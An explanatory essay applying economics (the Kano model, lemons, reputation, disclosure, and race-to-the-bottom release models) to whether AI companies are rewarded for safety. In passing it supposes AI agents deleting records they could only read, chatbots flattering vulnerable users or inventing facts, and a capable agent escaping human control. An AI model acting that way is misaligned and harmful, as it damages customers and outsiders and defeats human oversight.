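# Do markets reward AI safety that customers take for granted?

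## What does it mean for customers to take safety for granted?

An AI product is safe to the extent that it avoids harming its users and everyone else. The possible harms range from a chatbot inventing a court case to a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Companies that develop AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compete for customers, and each decides for itself how long to test a model, how tightly to restrict it and when to release it. They spend money on testing and lose sales when they delay a release. Whether customers repay those costs is an economic question that carmakers, airlines and food companies faced long before AI companies did.

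Many customers are businesses. A provider develops a model, and a deployer builds that model into a product or uses it in its own work, as a bank does when it puts a chatbot on its website.

Daniela Amodei, the president and co-founder of Anthropic, said in a talk at Stanford's business school in spring 2026 that safety and revenue conflict less than people expect (transcript in McDowell, 2026). Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which she said avoid risk and do not want models that invent facts or produce harmful output. "It's actually really good for business to be safe," she said. She has a commercial interest in the claim, because Anthropic sells itself as the safety-minded supplier, but it has some support in the business press. Kahn wrote in Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* that the emphasis on safety was helping the company win over large firms. However,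 Amodei's brother Dario, now Anthropic's chief executive, grew concerned while at OpenAI that market incentives could help undermine safety, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*.

A sceptic can accept all of Daniela Amodei's premises and still deny that safety wins customers. No car buyer wants bad brakes, but few choose between two new cars on their brakes, because they assume that both sets work. On this view, a safe AI product earns its maker nothing extra, because customers already assumed it was safe. What customers refuse to accept is a separate matter from what they will pay more for, and researchers can measure each with its own questions, using a Japanese method from the 1980s.

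### The Kano model

In *Attractive Quality and Must-Be Quality*, Kano, Seraku and colleagues (1984) argued that there are several kinds of quality, not a single scale on which more of anything good makes customers happier. They tested the idea on consumers' opinions of television sets and table clocks. The usual English guide, *Kano's Methods for Understanding Customer-defined Quality* (Berger, Blauth, Boger and colleagues, 1993), is a compendium by practitioners that illustrates the categories with a car.

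Fuel economy is a performance quality, which means drivers are more satisfied the more of it they get, so carmakers compete on it. Brakes are a must-be quality, or baseline expectation. Drivers are angry if their brakes are poor, but no more than neutral if they are good. An attractive quality pleases customers who have it, but those without it don't miss it. The example in 1993 was a radio aerial that retracted by itself. Customers can also be indifferent to a feature or prefer not to have it, which is recorded as "reverse" in this method.

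A researcher classifies each feature by asking respondents how they would feel if the product had it and how they would feel if it did not. Respondents answer each question with one of five phrases, and a table converts the pair of answers into a category.

| If the feature is present | Absent: I like it | Absent: it must be that way | Absent: neutral | Absent: I can live with it | Absent: I dislike it |
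|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I like it | Contradictory | Attractive | Attractive | Attractive | Performance |
| It must be that way | Reverse | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent | Must-be |
| Neutral | Reverse | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent | Must-be |
| I can live with it | Reverse | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent | Must-be |
| I dislike it | Reverse | Reverse | Reverse | Reverse | Contradictory |

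The dispute about AI safety concerns the right-hand column, which contains people who dislike the absence of a feature. The feature is a performance quality for those who also like having it and a must-be for those who merely expect it. Amodei's remark that businesses do not want unsafe models places them in this column, but it does not show whether they like having safety or merely expect it.

Different people give different answers, so the researcher has to combine them. The simplest way is to take the most common category. Mike Timko, an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, found that this threw away too much and proposed two scores instead, which Berger and colleagues printed. With A, P, M and I for the numbers of attractive, performance, must-be and indifferent responses, they are:

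Better = (A + P) / (A + P + M + I)

Worse = −(P + M) / (A + P + M + I)

Suppose that 100 buyers answer questions about a safety feature, and the table classifies 10 of them as attractive, 25 as performance, 50 as must-be and 15 as indifferent. Better is then 0.35, because having the feature raises satisfaction for 35% of buyers, and Worse is −0.75, because lacking it lowers satisfaction for 75%. Must-be is the most common classification, but a seller could still aim at the 35% whose satisfaction the feature would raise. The scores are based on counts of buyers, so they don't measure how much any buyer would pay. Timko also suspected that their statistical uncertainty was tens of percent.

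Practitioners conclude from the model that a company should satisfy every must-be requirement, keep up with the market leaders on performance qualities and add a few attractive ones. Berger and colleagues consider further work on a must-be quality less productive than work on the other two kinds once it is satisfactory. Applied to safety, this advice gives a company little reason to go beyond the level customers find satisfactory, which may be well below what a safety engineer would choose. A must-be quality can still decide a sale if one seller visibly falls short, but not when every seller appears to meet the required level. What happens to profits then depends on how much buyers can see.

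### Does safety behave like a must-be quality?

Some of the clearest survey evidence comes from medicine. In *Prioritization of Quality Principles for Health Apps Using the Kano Model*, Malinka, von Jan and Albrecht (2022) asked members of two German orthopaedic societies about nine qualities of health apps. Of the 382 who completed the survey, 254 gave answers that classed freedom from disproportionate risk as a must-be, and 294 gave answers that did the same for compliance with data protection and health regulations. Timko's satisfaction and dissatisfaction scores for risk were about 26% and minus 95% across the whole sample, which means that about a quarter of the doctors would be pleased by a safe app and almost all would object to a risky one.

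That fits the brakes analogy closely, perhaps too closely, because all nine qualities came out as must-be, even efficient use of the phone's battery. The basic method therefore barely separated safety from the other qualities. The wording also made a must-be rating for risk more likely, because few people will say they do not mind "disproportionate" risks. Only 4% of the invited doctors finished the survey. Among the few with little interest in digital technology, most qualities fell in the indifferent region, and risk was near its border with must-be.

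*Biomimetic Wearable Device for Dysphagia* reports similar results from a smaller survey, in which 94 patients and carers considered a device for people with difficulty swallowing. The survey classified a real-time cough alert and stable neck support as must-be features, with dissatisfaction scores of 79% and 69%, and a mode that hides the device from other people as attractive. However, the alert and the support are close to being the purpose of the device, so the result may be as much about basic function as about safety.

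For *Kano Model Deployment and its Relation to Customer Centricity*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Stegemyr and Thell (2021) surveyed 132 people who work with machine-guarding equipment, which stops industrial machines from injuring workers. They did not ask whether the equipment should reliably stop the machine, so although none of the twenty attributes they tested was must-be, the result is not a counterexample to the idea that customers take safety for granted. The attributes were things like a wireless link, a mobile app, a waterproof casing and customisable push buttons. Stegemyr and Thell say the most likely reason for the result is that they favoured novel features over established ones. The attribute closest to trust was a well-known brand, which they linked to the need to rely on the producer if something went wrong, and 53% of respondents were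 indifferent to it.

In the same thesis, the results depended heavily on the scoring rule. When each attribute was classified by its most common answer, six were attractive, thirteen were indifferent and one was a tie. A second rule compares the combined attractive, performance and must-be answers with all the rest, then picks the largest category in the larger group. Under that rule, the same answers made twelve attributes attractive and eight indifferent. A library of ready-made software, for example, changed from indifferent to attractive.

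Chapman and Callegaro (2022) tested Kano's method empirically and questioned its validity on several counts. They also found that categories may be unreliable with fewer than 200 respondents, and both the swallowing study and the Chalmers thesis had fewer. Mikulić and Prebežac (2011), in *A critical review of techniques for classifying quality attributes*, compared five ways of sorting qualities into Kano's categories. They judged that only Kano's questionnaire and asking respondents directly to pick a category can work while a product is still being designed. They considered the analysis of complaints and compliments valid but questioned its reliability, which is a reason for caution about inferring a must-be quality from angry reviews. An article in Quirk's, a magazine for market researchers, objects that Kano defined the categories by satisfaction and acceptance but gave respondents a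 mixed set of feelings to choose from.

The wording of the answers matters a great deal for safety, because a single answer separates a performance quality from a must-be. Berger and colleagues report that customers abroad of the software company BBN thought "it must be that way" was stronger praise than "I like it that way". A respondent who cares intensely about safety might therefore choose "it must be that way" and be counted among people whom extra safety does not please. Two BBN employees also asked why a current customer who calls a missing feature a must-be is using the product. The same question applies to people who call accuracy essential but keep using a chatbot that makes things up.

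Qualities can also change category over time. According to Stegemyr and Thell, Kano argued in 2001 that qualities tend to move from attractive to performance to must-be as customers get used to them. Other researchers have found other paths, including from indifference to performance and back, and nobody has established how long a quality usually stays in one category. If AI safety follows Kano's path, the first company to offer a new protection may win customers with it until they expect it from every company.

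Kano studies of AI products have so far done little to show which Kano category safety belongs to. Young, Lee and Hong (2024), in *User satisfaction with the service quality of ChatGPT*, surveyed 200 people and found must-be, performance and attractive factors in the service. Improving the must-be factors did little for satisfaction. This may be partly because must-be answers enter only the denominator of a score like Timko's Better. Car and Šimunić (2025), in *Customer Preferences Towards AI Functionalities in OTAs*, asked 228 respondents about twelve AI functions of travel-booking sites, but these were capabilities such as personalisation, price prediction, advanced search and chatbots. Even these classifications could be close, as with image-based search, which counted as attractive with 88 answers against 81 for indifferent.

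Other kinds of survey give mixed evidence. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) collected 159 wishes from users of AI chat assistants. The most common were for image and video generation (15.7%), memory across conversations (11.9%) and better factual accuracy (8.8%). Customers would tend to mention a must-be quality in complaints more than in wishes, and users did complain of invented answers. They also complained of refusals and sanitised writing, so some safety measures are "reverse" qualities for some customers. No one independently checked the coding of these answers. In *Designing Artificial Intelligence-Powered Health Care Assistants to Reach Vulnerable Populations*, by contrast, South African students choosing between hypothetical AI health assistants gave weight to both data privacy and personal advice that requires them to share data. At least some people therefore weigh a protection alongside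 other features when a choice includes it.

### Harms that buyers cannot see or do not suffer

Every Kano survey gives respondents information about a product's quality that real buyers have to find out for themselves. For example, respondents who are asked "If the brakes are poor, how do you feel?" don't have to work out whether the brakes are poor.

Economists sort the properties of goods by when a buyer can judge them. Buyers can check a search property, such as the price of a subscription, before they pay. They learn about an experience property, such as a chatbot's speed or tone, by using the product. They cannot judge a credence property even after use. Phillip Nelson distinguished search from experience properties in 1970, and Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence properties in 1973, with repair work as a leading example. A motorist who pays for a new part often cannot tell whether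 the old one needed replacing.

Confidentiality is a credence property of most AI products. *Generative Confidants* (2026) studied 24 people who use AI for emotional support, and 17 said they chose it partly because they felt safer from judgement and from unwanted sharing of what they had said. One participant thought the AI was unlikely to "spill information to someone without my permission", a belief that users cannot confirm or refute through ordinary conversation with it. These users value confidentiality enough for it to influence their choice of AI over a friend, but they can't reward the AI company that protects it best because they can't tell which company that is.

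Rare failures create a similar problem even when each failure is obvious. Suppose that one chatbot gives a seriously harmful answer once in 100,000 conversations and a rival does so once in 10,000. After 1,000 conversations each, about 99% of the first chatbot's users and 90% of the rival's will have seen no such answer. A company that runs a million conversations on each would expect about 10 failures from the first and 100 from the second, which is enough to tell them apart if its staff recognise and count the failures.

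Information does not help when the harm falls on somebody else. An externality is a harm or benefit to people who are neither buyer nor seller, such as smoke from a factory. Suppose a safeguard costs $3 per customer and prevents $2 of expected harm to the customer and $5 to strangers. A fully informed, self-interested customer will pay at most $2, so the seller cannot recover the cost, even though the safeguard prevents $7 of expected harm. This leads to underprovision, meaning firms supply less safety than they would if they counted the harm to everyone. An honest safety label, which could fix a credence problem, would fix this one only if enough customers were willing to pay to protect strangers.

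### Sorting the harms of AI

"AI safety" covers harms that differ in who suffers them and who can notice the risk. In the Stanford talk, Amodei included weapons, cyberattacks, child safety and misinformation under the term, and she urged companies to think ahead about "unintended externalities". The table sorts six harms on these two points, based on judgements about typical cases.

| Harm | Who bears it | Who can observe the risk |
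|---|---|---|
| False answers | The user, and people who rely on the user's work | The user, if the error comes to light; otherwise an expert |
| Data leaks | The user, and anyone whose data the user or deployer entered | The provider and deployer; others usually after a breach |
| Agents exceeding their authority | The customer whose systems the agent works in, and sometimes outsiders | The customer, if it keeps records and reads them |
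| Harm to vulnerable users | Children, people in distress and their families | The provider, from conversations; families often too late |
| Help to criminals | Victims who may never have used the product | The provider and specialist testers |
| Catastrophe | Everyone | Specialists, in part and with much uncertainty |

Customer pressure should work best on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as sending messages, editing files or spending money. If an agent deletes records that it had permission only to read, the company that bought it suffers the loss and has a good chance of finding the cause. Some false answers are much easier to notice than others. A customer can discover within seconds that code does not run, but a wrong figure in a market report may go unnoticed for years. When a deployer's chatbot misleads a member of the public, the first person harmed is someone who did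 not choose the model, and the deployer is affected only through a complaint, a lawsuit or a lost customer.

Data leaks can also harm people other than the buyer, since a hospital or bank enters information about people who took no part in the purchase. The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that it is the company's job to "use and protect user data with care". Making the seller responsible is reasonable, given how little users can check, but it also means that users have to take the company's word that it is protecting their data.

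Vulnerable users may not have a baseline expectation of safety. A lonely teenager may like a chatbot that always agrees and never suggests ending the conversation. For that user, a safeguard that makes the chatbot disagree or suggest stopping is a "reverse" quality. The teenager's parents would treat the same safeguard as a must-be, but they may neither pay for the product nor see the conversations.

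When a model helps a fraudster or a hacker, almost all the harm falls on people outside the transaction. Honest customers gain almost nothing directly when the model refuses such help, and they lose out when it wrongly refuses them. The unwanted behaviour that Amodei said businesses reject, such as invented facts and unpredictable output, mainly harms the buyer. By contrast, her example of a real conflict with customers was Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos-class model because of its potential for cyberattacks. In McDowell's transcript, she said that customers wanted the model and that it was uncomfortable to tell them to wait until the necessary security repairs were done. She explained the decision in terms of the company's mission and responsibility, and did not claim that customers had asked for the delay.

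A catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control over advanced AI, would harm customers along with everyone else, but one customer's purchase hardly changes its probability. A buyer who turns down the riskier model gives up its benefits and becomes almost no safer, because millions of other people still use it. Buyers also cannot learn about this risk from experience, as they might learn that a chatbot keeps getting facts wrong, because a product that could cause a catastrophe may work well for every customer before it causes one.

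## When does a seller profit from safety that buyers do not notice?

A company that makes its product safer can get its money back in three ways. It may win new customers, it keeps customers who would have left after a failure, and it avoids paying damages to the people whom the failure would have harmed. For any one kind of failure, its yearly return is:

Return = profit from new sales + fall in the chance of failure × (profit from customers who would have left + damages)

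If buyers treat safety as a baseline expectation, it earns the seller nothing from new sales. The seller can still profit from safety by keeping customers and avoiding lawsuits, because people who never thought about their brakes will change carmaker, or sue, when the brakes fail.

Suppose an AI company has 1 million customers and makes $100 a year from each. Each year it has a 10% chance of a public failure, such as a leak of private conversations, that drives away a fifth of its customers for a year. The failure would cost the company $20 million, so its expected cost is $2 million a year. Halving the chance of failure is worth $1 million a year, even if nobody chooses the company for its safety.

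Suppose the company also has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm to outsiders. The most it can lose is $1 billion, which is roughly what a business with a steady profit of $100 million a year is worth to investors who want a 10% return. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $100,000. Halving the chance would prevent $500,000 of expected harm to others each year but would be worth only $50,000 to the company. A safeguard that did this for $200,000 a year would prevent more harm than it costs, but shareholders would lose money on it. The benefit to the company would be even smaller if the victims could not identify it or if a court took less than everything it has.

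A company's loss from a failure can also exceed the harm done. Customers who leave after a leak mostly go to rivals, so much of the company's $20 million loss is a gain for those rivals. If the leak did only $5 million of harm, halving its chance would prevent $250,000 of expected harm but be worth $1 million to the company. Such a company may spend too much on preventing failures that are embarrassing but fairly harmless.

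Economists who study product liability do a similar calculation for each unit sold. In the simplest model that Daughety and Reinganum (2010), in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, survey, a firm chooses a level of care, x. More care raises its production cost, c(x). It lowers the harm that buyers expect to bear themselves, u(x), and the damages and legal costs that the firm expects to pay, v(x). Informed buyers subtract u(x) from the price they are willing to pay, so the firm ends up bearing all of

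u(x) + v(x) + c(x)

however the law divides the harm. It chooses the care that makes this sum smallest, which is also the best choice for society. A monopolist takes as much care as a firm in a competitive market does, and the result holds even if the law never makes sellers pay. However, the model assumes that buyers observe care before they buy and know the risk, and it leaves out harm to outsiders.

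### Lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the best-known account of what happens when buyers cannot judge quality. In its example, owners of used cars know how good their cars are but buyers do not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price.

In Akerlof's numerical example, the values that owners place on their cars are spread evenly between $0 and $2,000. Buyers value each car at one and a half times as much as its owner does, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so buyers refuse to pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw, and the average car on offer is worth about $560 to buyers. At every price, the cars on offer are worth less on average to buyers than the price,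 so nobody trades.

People buy AI products whose safety they cannot judge, so this market has not collapsed like the used-car market in Akerlof's model. Akerlof's sellers cannot change the quality of the cars they own, but an AI company decides how much testing to do. Daughety and Reinganum describe a market where buyers cannot observe that kind of decision and sellers owe no damages. The price depends on how much care buyers expect, so a firm cannot charge more for taking extra care. Every firm therefore takes the minimum care, and buyers who understand this expect it.

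A safeguard might cost the seller $3 per customer and spare each customer $8 of expected harm. If buyers could see it, they would pay up to $8 more, so the seller would install it. When they can't, the seller saves $3 by leaving it out and buyers who anticipate this pay $8 less, so buyer and seller together are $5 worse off than if it had been installed. Daughety and Reinganum point out that the seller may prefer to be liable for the harm, because liability would give buyers a reason to believe that it had taken care.

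Akerlof also observed that when buyers judge a product by the average quality on the market, most of the reward for good quality goes to sellers as a group. So one AI company's thorough testing that buyers don't see would help its competitors by making AI in general a little more trustworthy.

Unlike the suspicious buyers in these models, buyers who take safety for granted trust sellers. That trust may be reasonable, if something these buyers rarely think about gives sellers a motive to be careful, or it may be a mistake.

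### Reputation

A seller may provide safety that buyers do not notice in order to protect its reputation. Akerlof noted that a brand name lets disappointed buyers retaliate by no longer buying the brand. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when this threat is strong enough to prevent cheating. They assumed that no court enforces any promise, that buyers discover a product's quality by using it and tell all the other buyers, and that nobody buys again from a firm that supplied less than it promised. Even then, firms will cheat if competition has pushed the price down to cost, because they make no profit on future sales and so lose nothing when those sales stop.

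A firm keeps its promise only if it would lose more in future profit than it would gain by cheating. The price must therefore stay above cost. Klein and Leffler liken this extra profit, the reputation premium, to "protection money" that consumers pay.

The condition is easy to write down if a cheating firm sells no more than an honest one. Let m be the premium per customer, s the amount per customer that the firm saves by cheating and r the interest rate between one purchase and the next. An honest firm earns m every period, which is worth m/r today. A firm that cheats earns m + s once, which is worth (m + s)/(1 + r). Honesty pays better if

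m > r × s

If cheating saves $20 per customer and the interest rate is 5% a year, a premium of just over $1 is enough to deter cheating on a product that people buy every year. If they buy it every five years, the interest between purchases is about 28% and the premium has to be more than $5.50. Klein and Leffler therefore expected reputation to work better for goods that people buy often.

Their assumption that buyers always notice cheating suits the taste of a hamburger better than it suits safety. A company can skimp on safety for years before anything goes wrong. If its skimping comes to light with probability d in each period, the condition becomes

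m > r × s / d

With the same $20 saving and 5% interest, the premium must exceed $10 a year if the chance of exposure is 10% a year, $100 if it is 1%, and $10,000 if it is 1 in 10,000. The company in the opening example makes $100 a year from each customer, so fear for its reputation would stop it from skimping on protection against dangers that would expose it more than once a century on average, but not against rarer ones. This overstates the effect of reputation, because it assumes that every customer leaves for good. In the example, only a fifth leave, and they come back after a year.

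High profits attract new firms, and the competition would normally drive those profits down. Klein and Leffler argue that firms instead compete by spending on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as advertising, a famous name or an expensive shopfront. This spending works like a deposit that the firm loses if it cheats. An AI company's spending on a model could also work this way, to the extent that the company couldn't sell the model to someone else.

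As evidence that people pay for this kind of assurance, Klein and Leffler mention that generic brands had 7% of the market for ordinary aspirin but only 1% for children's aspirin. Parents apparently paid extra for a known brand when buying for their children. This is only one comparison, and it doesn't show that the branded aspirin was safer, but it suggests that people who never compare safety records may still pay for safety indirectly by choosing a known brand.

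The mechanism works only if customers know whose product failed. Klein and Leffler note that when customers can't tell, one firm's poor quality reduces sales across the whole industry, so each firm bears only part of the loss it causes. A bank's customers may not know which provider's model runs its chatbot, but the bank knows and can switch providers.

Reputation also works only if the firm expects future sales. If everyone knows the date of a firm's last sale, the firm will cheat on that sale, because it has no later ones to lose. Buyers will expect this and refuse to pay for quality at the end, which makes the sale before it effectively the last, and so on back to the start. Uncertainty about the end date can prevent this. Growth helps too, because a firm with expanding sales has more to lose and needs a smaller premium to keep its quality up. By the same reasoning, reputation should restrain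 a fast-growing AI company more than one that is about to run out of money.

### Marginal buyers and mistaken buyers

Even buyers who understand safety perfectly may not get as much safety as they would pay for. Spence's *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975) considers a monopolist that chooses both price and quality. Such a monopolist sets quality to suit its marginal buyers, those close to not buying at all. The price does not reflect how much quality is worth to the other buyers, since they would have bought anyway.

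Suppose a safeguard costs $4 per customer and is worth $7 to the average customer but only $2 to those close to leaving. If the company charges everyone the same price, it can raise that price by only $2 before it starts to lose customers, so it leaves the safeguard out. If the two values were reversed, the company would install the safeguard even though it costs more than it is worth to the average customer.

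There is no general answer for AI, because the seller's incentive depends on which buyers are marginal, meaning undecided about buying or keeping the product. If they are cautious firms such as hospitals and banks, a provider has good reason to offer more safety than its existing customers would ask for. If they are casual users who might cancel because the chatbot refuses too many requests, it has reason to offer less. A Kano survey can count the buyers a safeguard would please, but researchers can infer little about the seller's return from that count unless they also know which buyers are marginal.

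Other buyers misjudge the risk. Spence studied this problem in a 1977 paper, *Consumer Misperceptions, Product Failure and Producer Liability*. According to Daughety and Reinganum's summary, competitive sellers who owe no damages take the wrong amount of care if buyers overestimate or underestimate safety.

A seller's incentive to make a product safer depends on how much a real improvement changes the harm buyers expect. Suppose a safeguard costs $3 and cuts a buyer's expected harm from $12 to $4, making it worth $8. Buyers who think every risk is a quarter of its true size will pay only $2 for it, so the seller leaves it out. Buyers who think every risk is twice its true size would pay $16, so the seller could profit from installing it even if it cost $12. Buyers who overestimate the harm by $5 both with and without the safeguard would still pay $8 for it, though they might be less willing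 to buy the product.

In the extreme case, buyers take safety completely for granted. They assume the risk is zero with or without the safeguard, so they pay nothing for it. They also buy more of a dangerous product than they would if they knew the risk. Polinsky and Rogerson (1983), in *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power*, found that strict liability gives sellers the right incentive to prevent accidents even when buyers underestimate their losses. However, sellers with market power will sell too little.

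### Why don't the safest sellers speak up?

The obvious response for a safe seller is to tell buyers how safe its product is. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure About Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both from 1981, suggested that competition would force almost all other sellers to do the same.

Suppose five sellers have products worth $10, $20, $30, $40 and $50 to a buyer, depending on how safe they are. If none discloses anything, buyers will pay the average, $30. The sellers of the $40 and $50 products can get more by proving how safe their products are, so they disclose. The three remaining products are worth $20 on average, so the seller of the $30 product has a reason to disclose. That leaves an average of $15, and the seller of the $20 product discloses too. Buyers can then infer that the only silent seller has the $10 product.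 Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism", because the buyer assumes that a seller withholds information only when it is very unfavourable.

If this worked for AI, governments would not need to make companies publish safety tests. But Milgrom assumes that a salesman can conceal facts but cannot misreport them, either because the buyer can check or because the law forbids false claims. He also assumes that disclosure costs nothing and that the buyer can tell when something is missing.

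None of this is guaranteed for AI. A buyer can't easily check a claim that a model is unlikely to help someone build a weapon, and may not know which tests the company could have run. Disclosure also costs money. If an independent audit in the five-seller example costs $12 per customer, the sellers of the $50 and $40 products still pay for one, but the seller of the $30 product stays silent, because that brings in $20 and an audit would leave only $18. Buyers can no longer tell the $30 product from the $10 one. A company also can't disclose what it has never measured. According to Daughety and Reinganum, economists have found that a rule requiring firms to disclose what they know can discourage them from finding out.

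Buyers who take safety for granted further weaken the incentive to disclose, because they assume that a silent seller's product is good rather than bad. If they believe that every product is worth $50 unless they hear otherwise, none of the five sellers gains by disclosing, and the four with worse products gain by keeping quiet, so the chain of disclosures never starts.

Sellers can sometimes signal safety by charging a high price. In a model by Daughety and Reinganum, a safer product costs more to make and sellers owe no damages. The maker of the safe product charges so much that a rival with an unsafe product would rather sell more units at a lower price than imitate it. Careful buyers can then infer safety from the price, but fewer of them get the safe product than if they could see which product was safe. If sellers have to pay for most of the harm, a safe product may cost its maker less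 overall, in which case a low price signals safety. Someone buying an AI system would therefore need to know who pays for failures before judging its safety by its price.

*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) also offers a theory of why rivals might keep quiet about each other's faults even when talking is free. It considers buyers who don't think about the price of extras, such as printer ink. In its main example, a hotel room costs Hilton $100 to provide. Guests who don't plan ahead also spend $20 on parking, phone calls and room service, which the example assumes cost the hotel nothing. Competition therefore lowers the advertised room price to $80.

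A rival called Transparent could warn travellers about the extras and offer a room for $100 with everything included. But a traveller who understands the warning can do better by taking Hilton's $80 room and avoiding the extras, for instance by bringing a mobile phone. If that causes $10 worth of inconvenience, the total is $90. Transparent's campaign then costs Hilton money but wins Transparent no guests. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

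In this model, sellers can keep hiding the extras if the share of inattentive buyers is greater than the cost of avoiding the extras divided by their price. Avoiding the hotel's extras costs a guest $10 and buying them costs $20, so more than half of guests must be inattentive. If avoiding them cost $18, more than 90% would have to be. The conclusion therefore depends on informed buyers being able to avoid the extras for much less than their price.

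Some AI failures fit that description. If a cheap chatbot invents legal citations and a safer rival publishes both products' error rates, a lawyer who reads the figures might keep the cheap chatbot and check every citation. Confidentiality is different, because users can protect themselves only by withholding information, which may defeat the purpose of using the product. A believable warning about leaks could therefore win customers for a rival. The analogy with hotels is also incomplete, because Hilton collects the $20 that careless guests spend and can use it to cut the price of the room. An AI company that leaves out a safeguard saves the cost of providing it, but the harm to its customers brings it no revenue.

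Gabaix and Laibson give another reason for firms to stay silent, which applies more directly to safety. A warning about hidden costs may make some buyers leave the market instead of switching to the firm that gave it. An AI company that tells the public how dangerous its rivals' chatbots are might persuade some people not to use chatbots at all.

The evidence Gabaix and Laibson cite concerns prices. In one study, only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the printer, and in a British survey about half said they had no information about their own bank's charges. They acknowledge that such ignorance does not prove that sellers hid anything. Bank customers learn to avoid fees as they gain experience. Chatbot users can learn about frequent errors in the same way, but experience teaches them little about rare failures.

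### Which failures do sellers have reason to prevent?

These theories make different predictions for different failures. A failure is traceable if people can find out which company's product caused it. The table applies when most buyers take safety for granted and care mainly about harm to themselves.

| Failure | If buyers bear the harm | If outsiders bear the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent and traceable | Strong incentive to prevent it, because buyers learn which product fails and leave | Incentive depends mainly on damages |
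| Rare but traceable | Incentive depends on damages and on how much future profit the seller would lose | Incentive too weak if the harm is more than the firm can pay |
| Frequent but untraceable | Weak incentive, because buyers blame the whole industry or nobody | Almost no incentive |
| Rare and untraceable | Almost no incentive | Almost no incentive |

An agent that regularly deletes its customer's files belongs at the top left, and sellers should have enough incentive to prevent that without legal pressure. False answers are harder to place because users notice some at once but never discover others. Leaks of private conversations may be rare, and they are traceable only if someone can show where the data came from.

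Making the cause easier to trace would do only a limited amount to prevent catastrophic harm to outsiders, because a company cannot pay more than it has. In the opening example, the company already expected to lose everything it had, and it still counted only a tenth of the harm. The same expected harm, $1 million a year, could instead come from a 1-in-100 chance each year of causing $100 million of harm. The company could pay for that accident in full, and if courts made it do so, it would have the right incentive to prevent it.

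However, one safeguard can prevent several kinds of failure. A system that stops an agent from using computers without permission protects the customer's budget, and it might also stop a much more capable agent from escaping human control. Suppose a measure costing $800,000 a year would halve both risks in the opening example. The company would buy it, because it would gain $1 million from keeping its customers and $50,000 from the lower risk of ruin. Outsiders would also get $500,000 of protection. A measure that halved only the risk to outsiders would have to cost less than $50,000 for the company to profit from it.

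## Does competition between AI developers raise or lower safety?

Reputation keeps sellers careful partly because customers can leave a careless one, which they can do only if it has competitors. But competition also gives a seller a reason to hurry, because a rival may win its customers while it is still testing.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety, even if every company would prefer that they all took more care. Economists call this a collective action problem. Askell and colleagues listed five things that make cooperation more likely: trust that others will cooperate, a large gain if everyone does, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain for one that exploits the others' caution, and a bad outcome if nobody cooperates.

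Their paper did not estimate how strong these forces are. Two papers from 2026 model the problem mathematically, one looking at when to release a product and the other at how much to spend on making it safe.

### When to release

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) starts with a model of one firm over two periods. The firm's product is either safe or unsafe, and the firm knows only the probability of each. It can release the product at once, or test it in the first period and decide in the second whether to release it. A safe product earns a profit in each period it is on sale. It also gives customers a consumer surplus, the value they get beyond the price they pay. An unsafe product causes a disaster in the period of its release, and the firm then pays for part of the harm and withdraws the product. Testing never shows a safe product to be unsafe, but it may fail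 to detect an unsafe one.

The firm makes the same choice that society would if

(harm − liability) / liability = consumer surplus / profit

The left side compares the harm the firm does not pay for with the harm it does pay for. The right side compares the benefit the firm does not keep with the benefit it keeps. A firm that keeps a quarter of its product's benefit should therefore pay for a quarter of the harm.

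Suppose a safe product earns its developer $100 million a period and gives customers a surplus of $300 million, while an unsafe one does $2 billion of harm. The condition then requires a liability of $500 million, because the $1.5 billion of harm the firm doesn't pay for is three times the liability, just as the surplus is three times the profit. If tests catch 80% of unsafe products and both periods count equally, the firm's best choice depends on its liability as follows.

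| Liability | Release at once if the chance of being unsafe is | Test first if it is | Never release if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | below 56% | 56% to 83% | above 83% |
| $500 million (matches society's interest) | below 20% | 20% to 50% | above 50% |
| $2 billion | below 6% | 6% to 20% | above 20% |

A firm that had to pay for all the harm from a disaster would be too cautious, because it would collect only a quarter of the benefit of a success. Making a firm pay for all the harm gives it the right incentive to take precautions with a product it will sell anyway, but here the firm is deciding whether and when to sell.

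Choi and colleagues then add a second, identical firm. If both sell, they split the market, and each earns half the profit or pays half the liability. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half the market after its rival arrives. Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect such an advantage in AI. Early users supply data that improve the product, a developer with a better model can use it to build the next one faster, and customers find it hard to switch once an AI system has learned their habits.

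To see how this changes the decision, suppose that the liability is still $500 million, the product has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and the tests are perfect, so a firm that waits never causes an accident. A firm that releases at once has an 80% chance of earning $100 million and a 20% chance of losing $500 million, for an expected first-period loss of $20 million. A firm with no competitor would therefore wait. Now suppose that there are two firms, that the first to release keeps 80% of the market, and that their products are so similar that either both are safe or neither is. The table gives one firm's expected profit over both periods.

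| | Rival waits | Rival releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | $40 million | $16 million |
| Firm releases at once | $44 million | $30 million |

Whatever the rival does, the firm earns more by releasing at once. The same is true for the rival, so both release and earn $30 million each instead of the $40 million each they would have earned by both waiting. The expected loss to society as a whole is $80 million compared with waiting, even though the liability is exactly right for a single firm. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. In this example, fear contributes more to the race than greed, since a firm gains only $4 million by releasing before a patient rival but loses $14 million by waiting while the rival releases.

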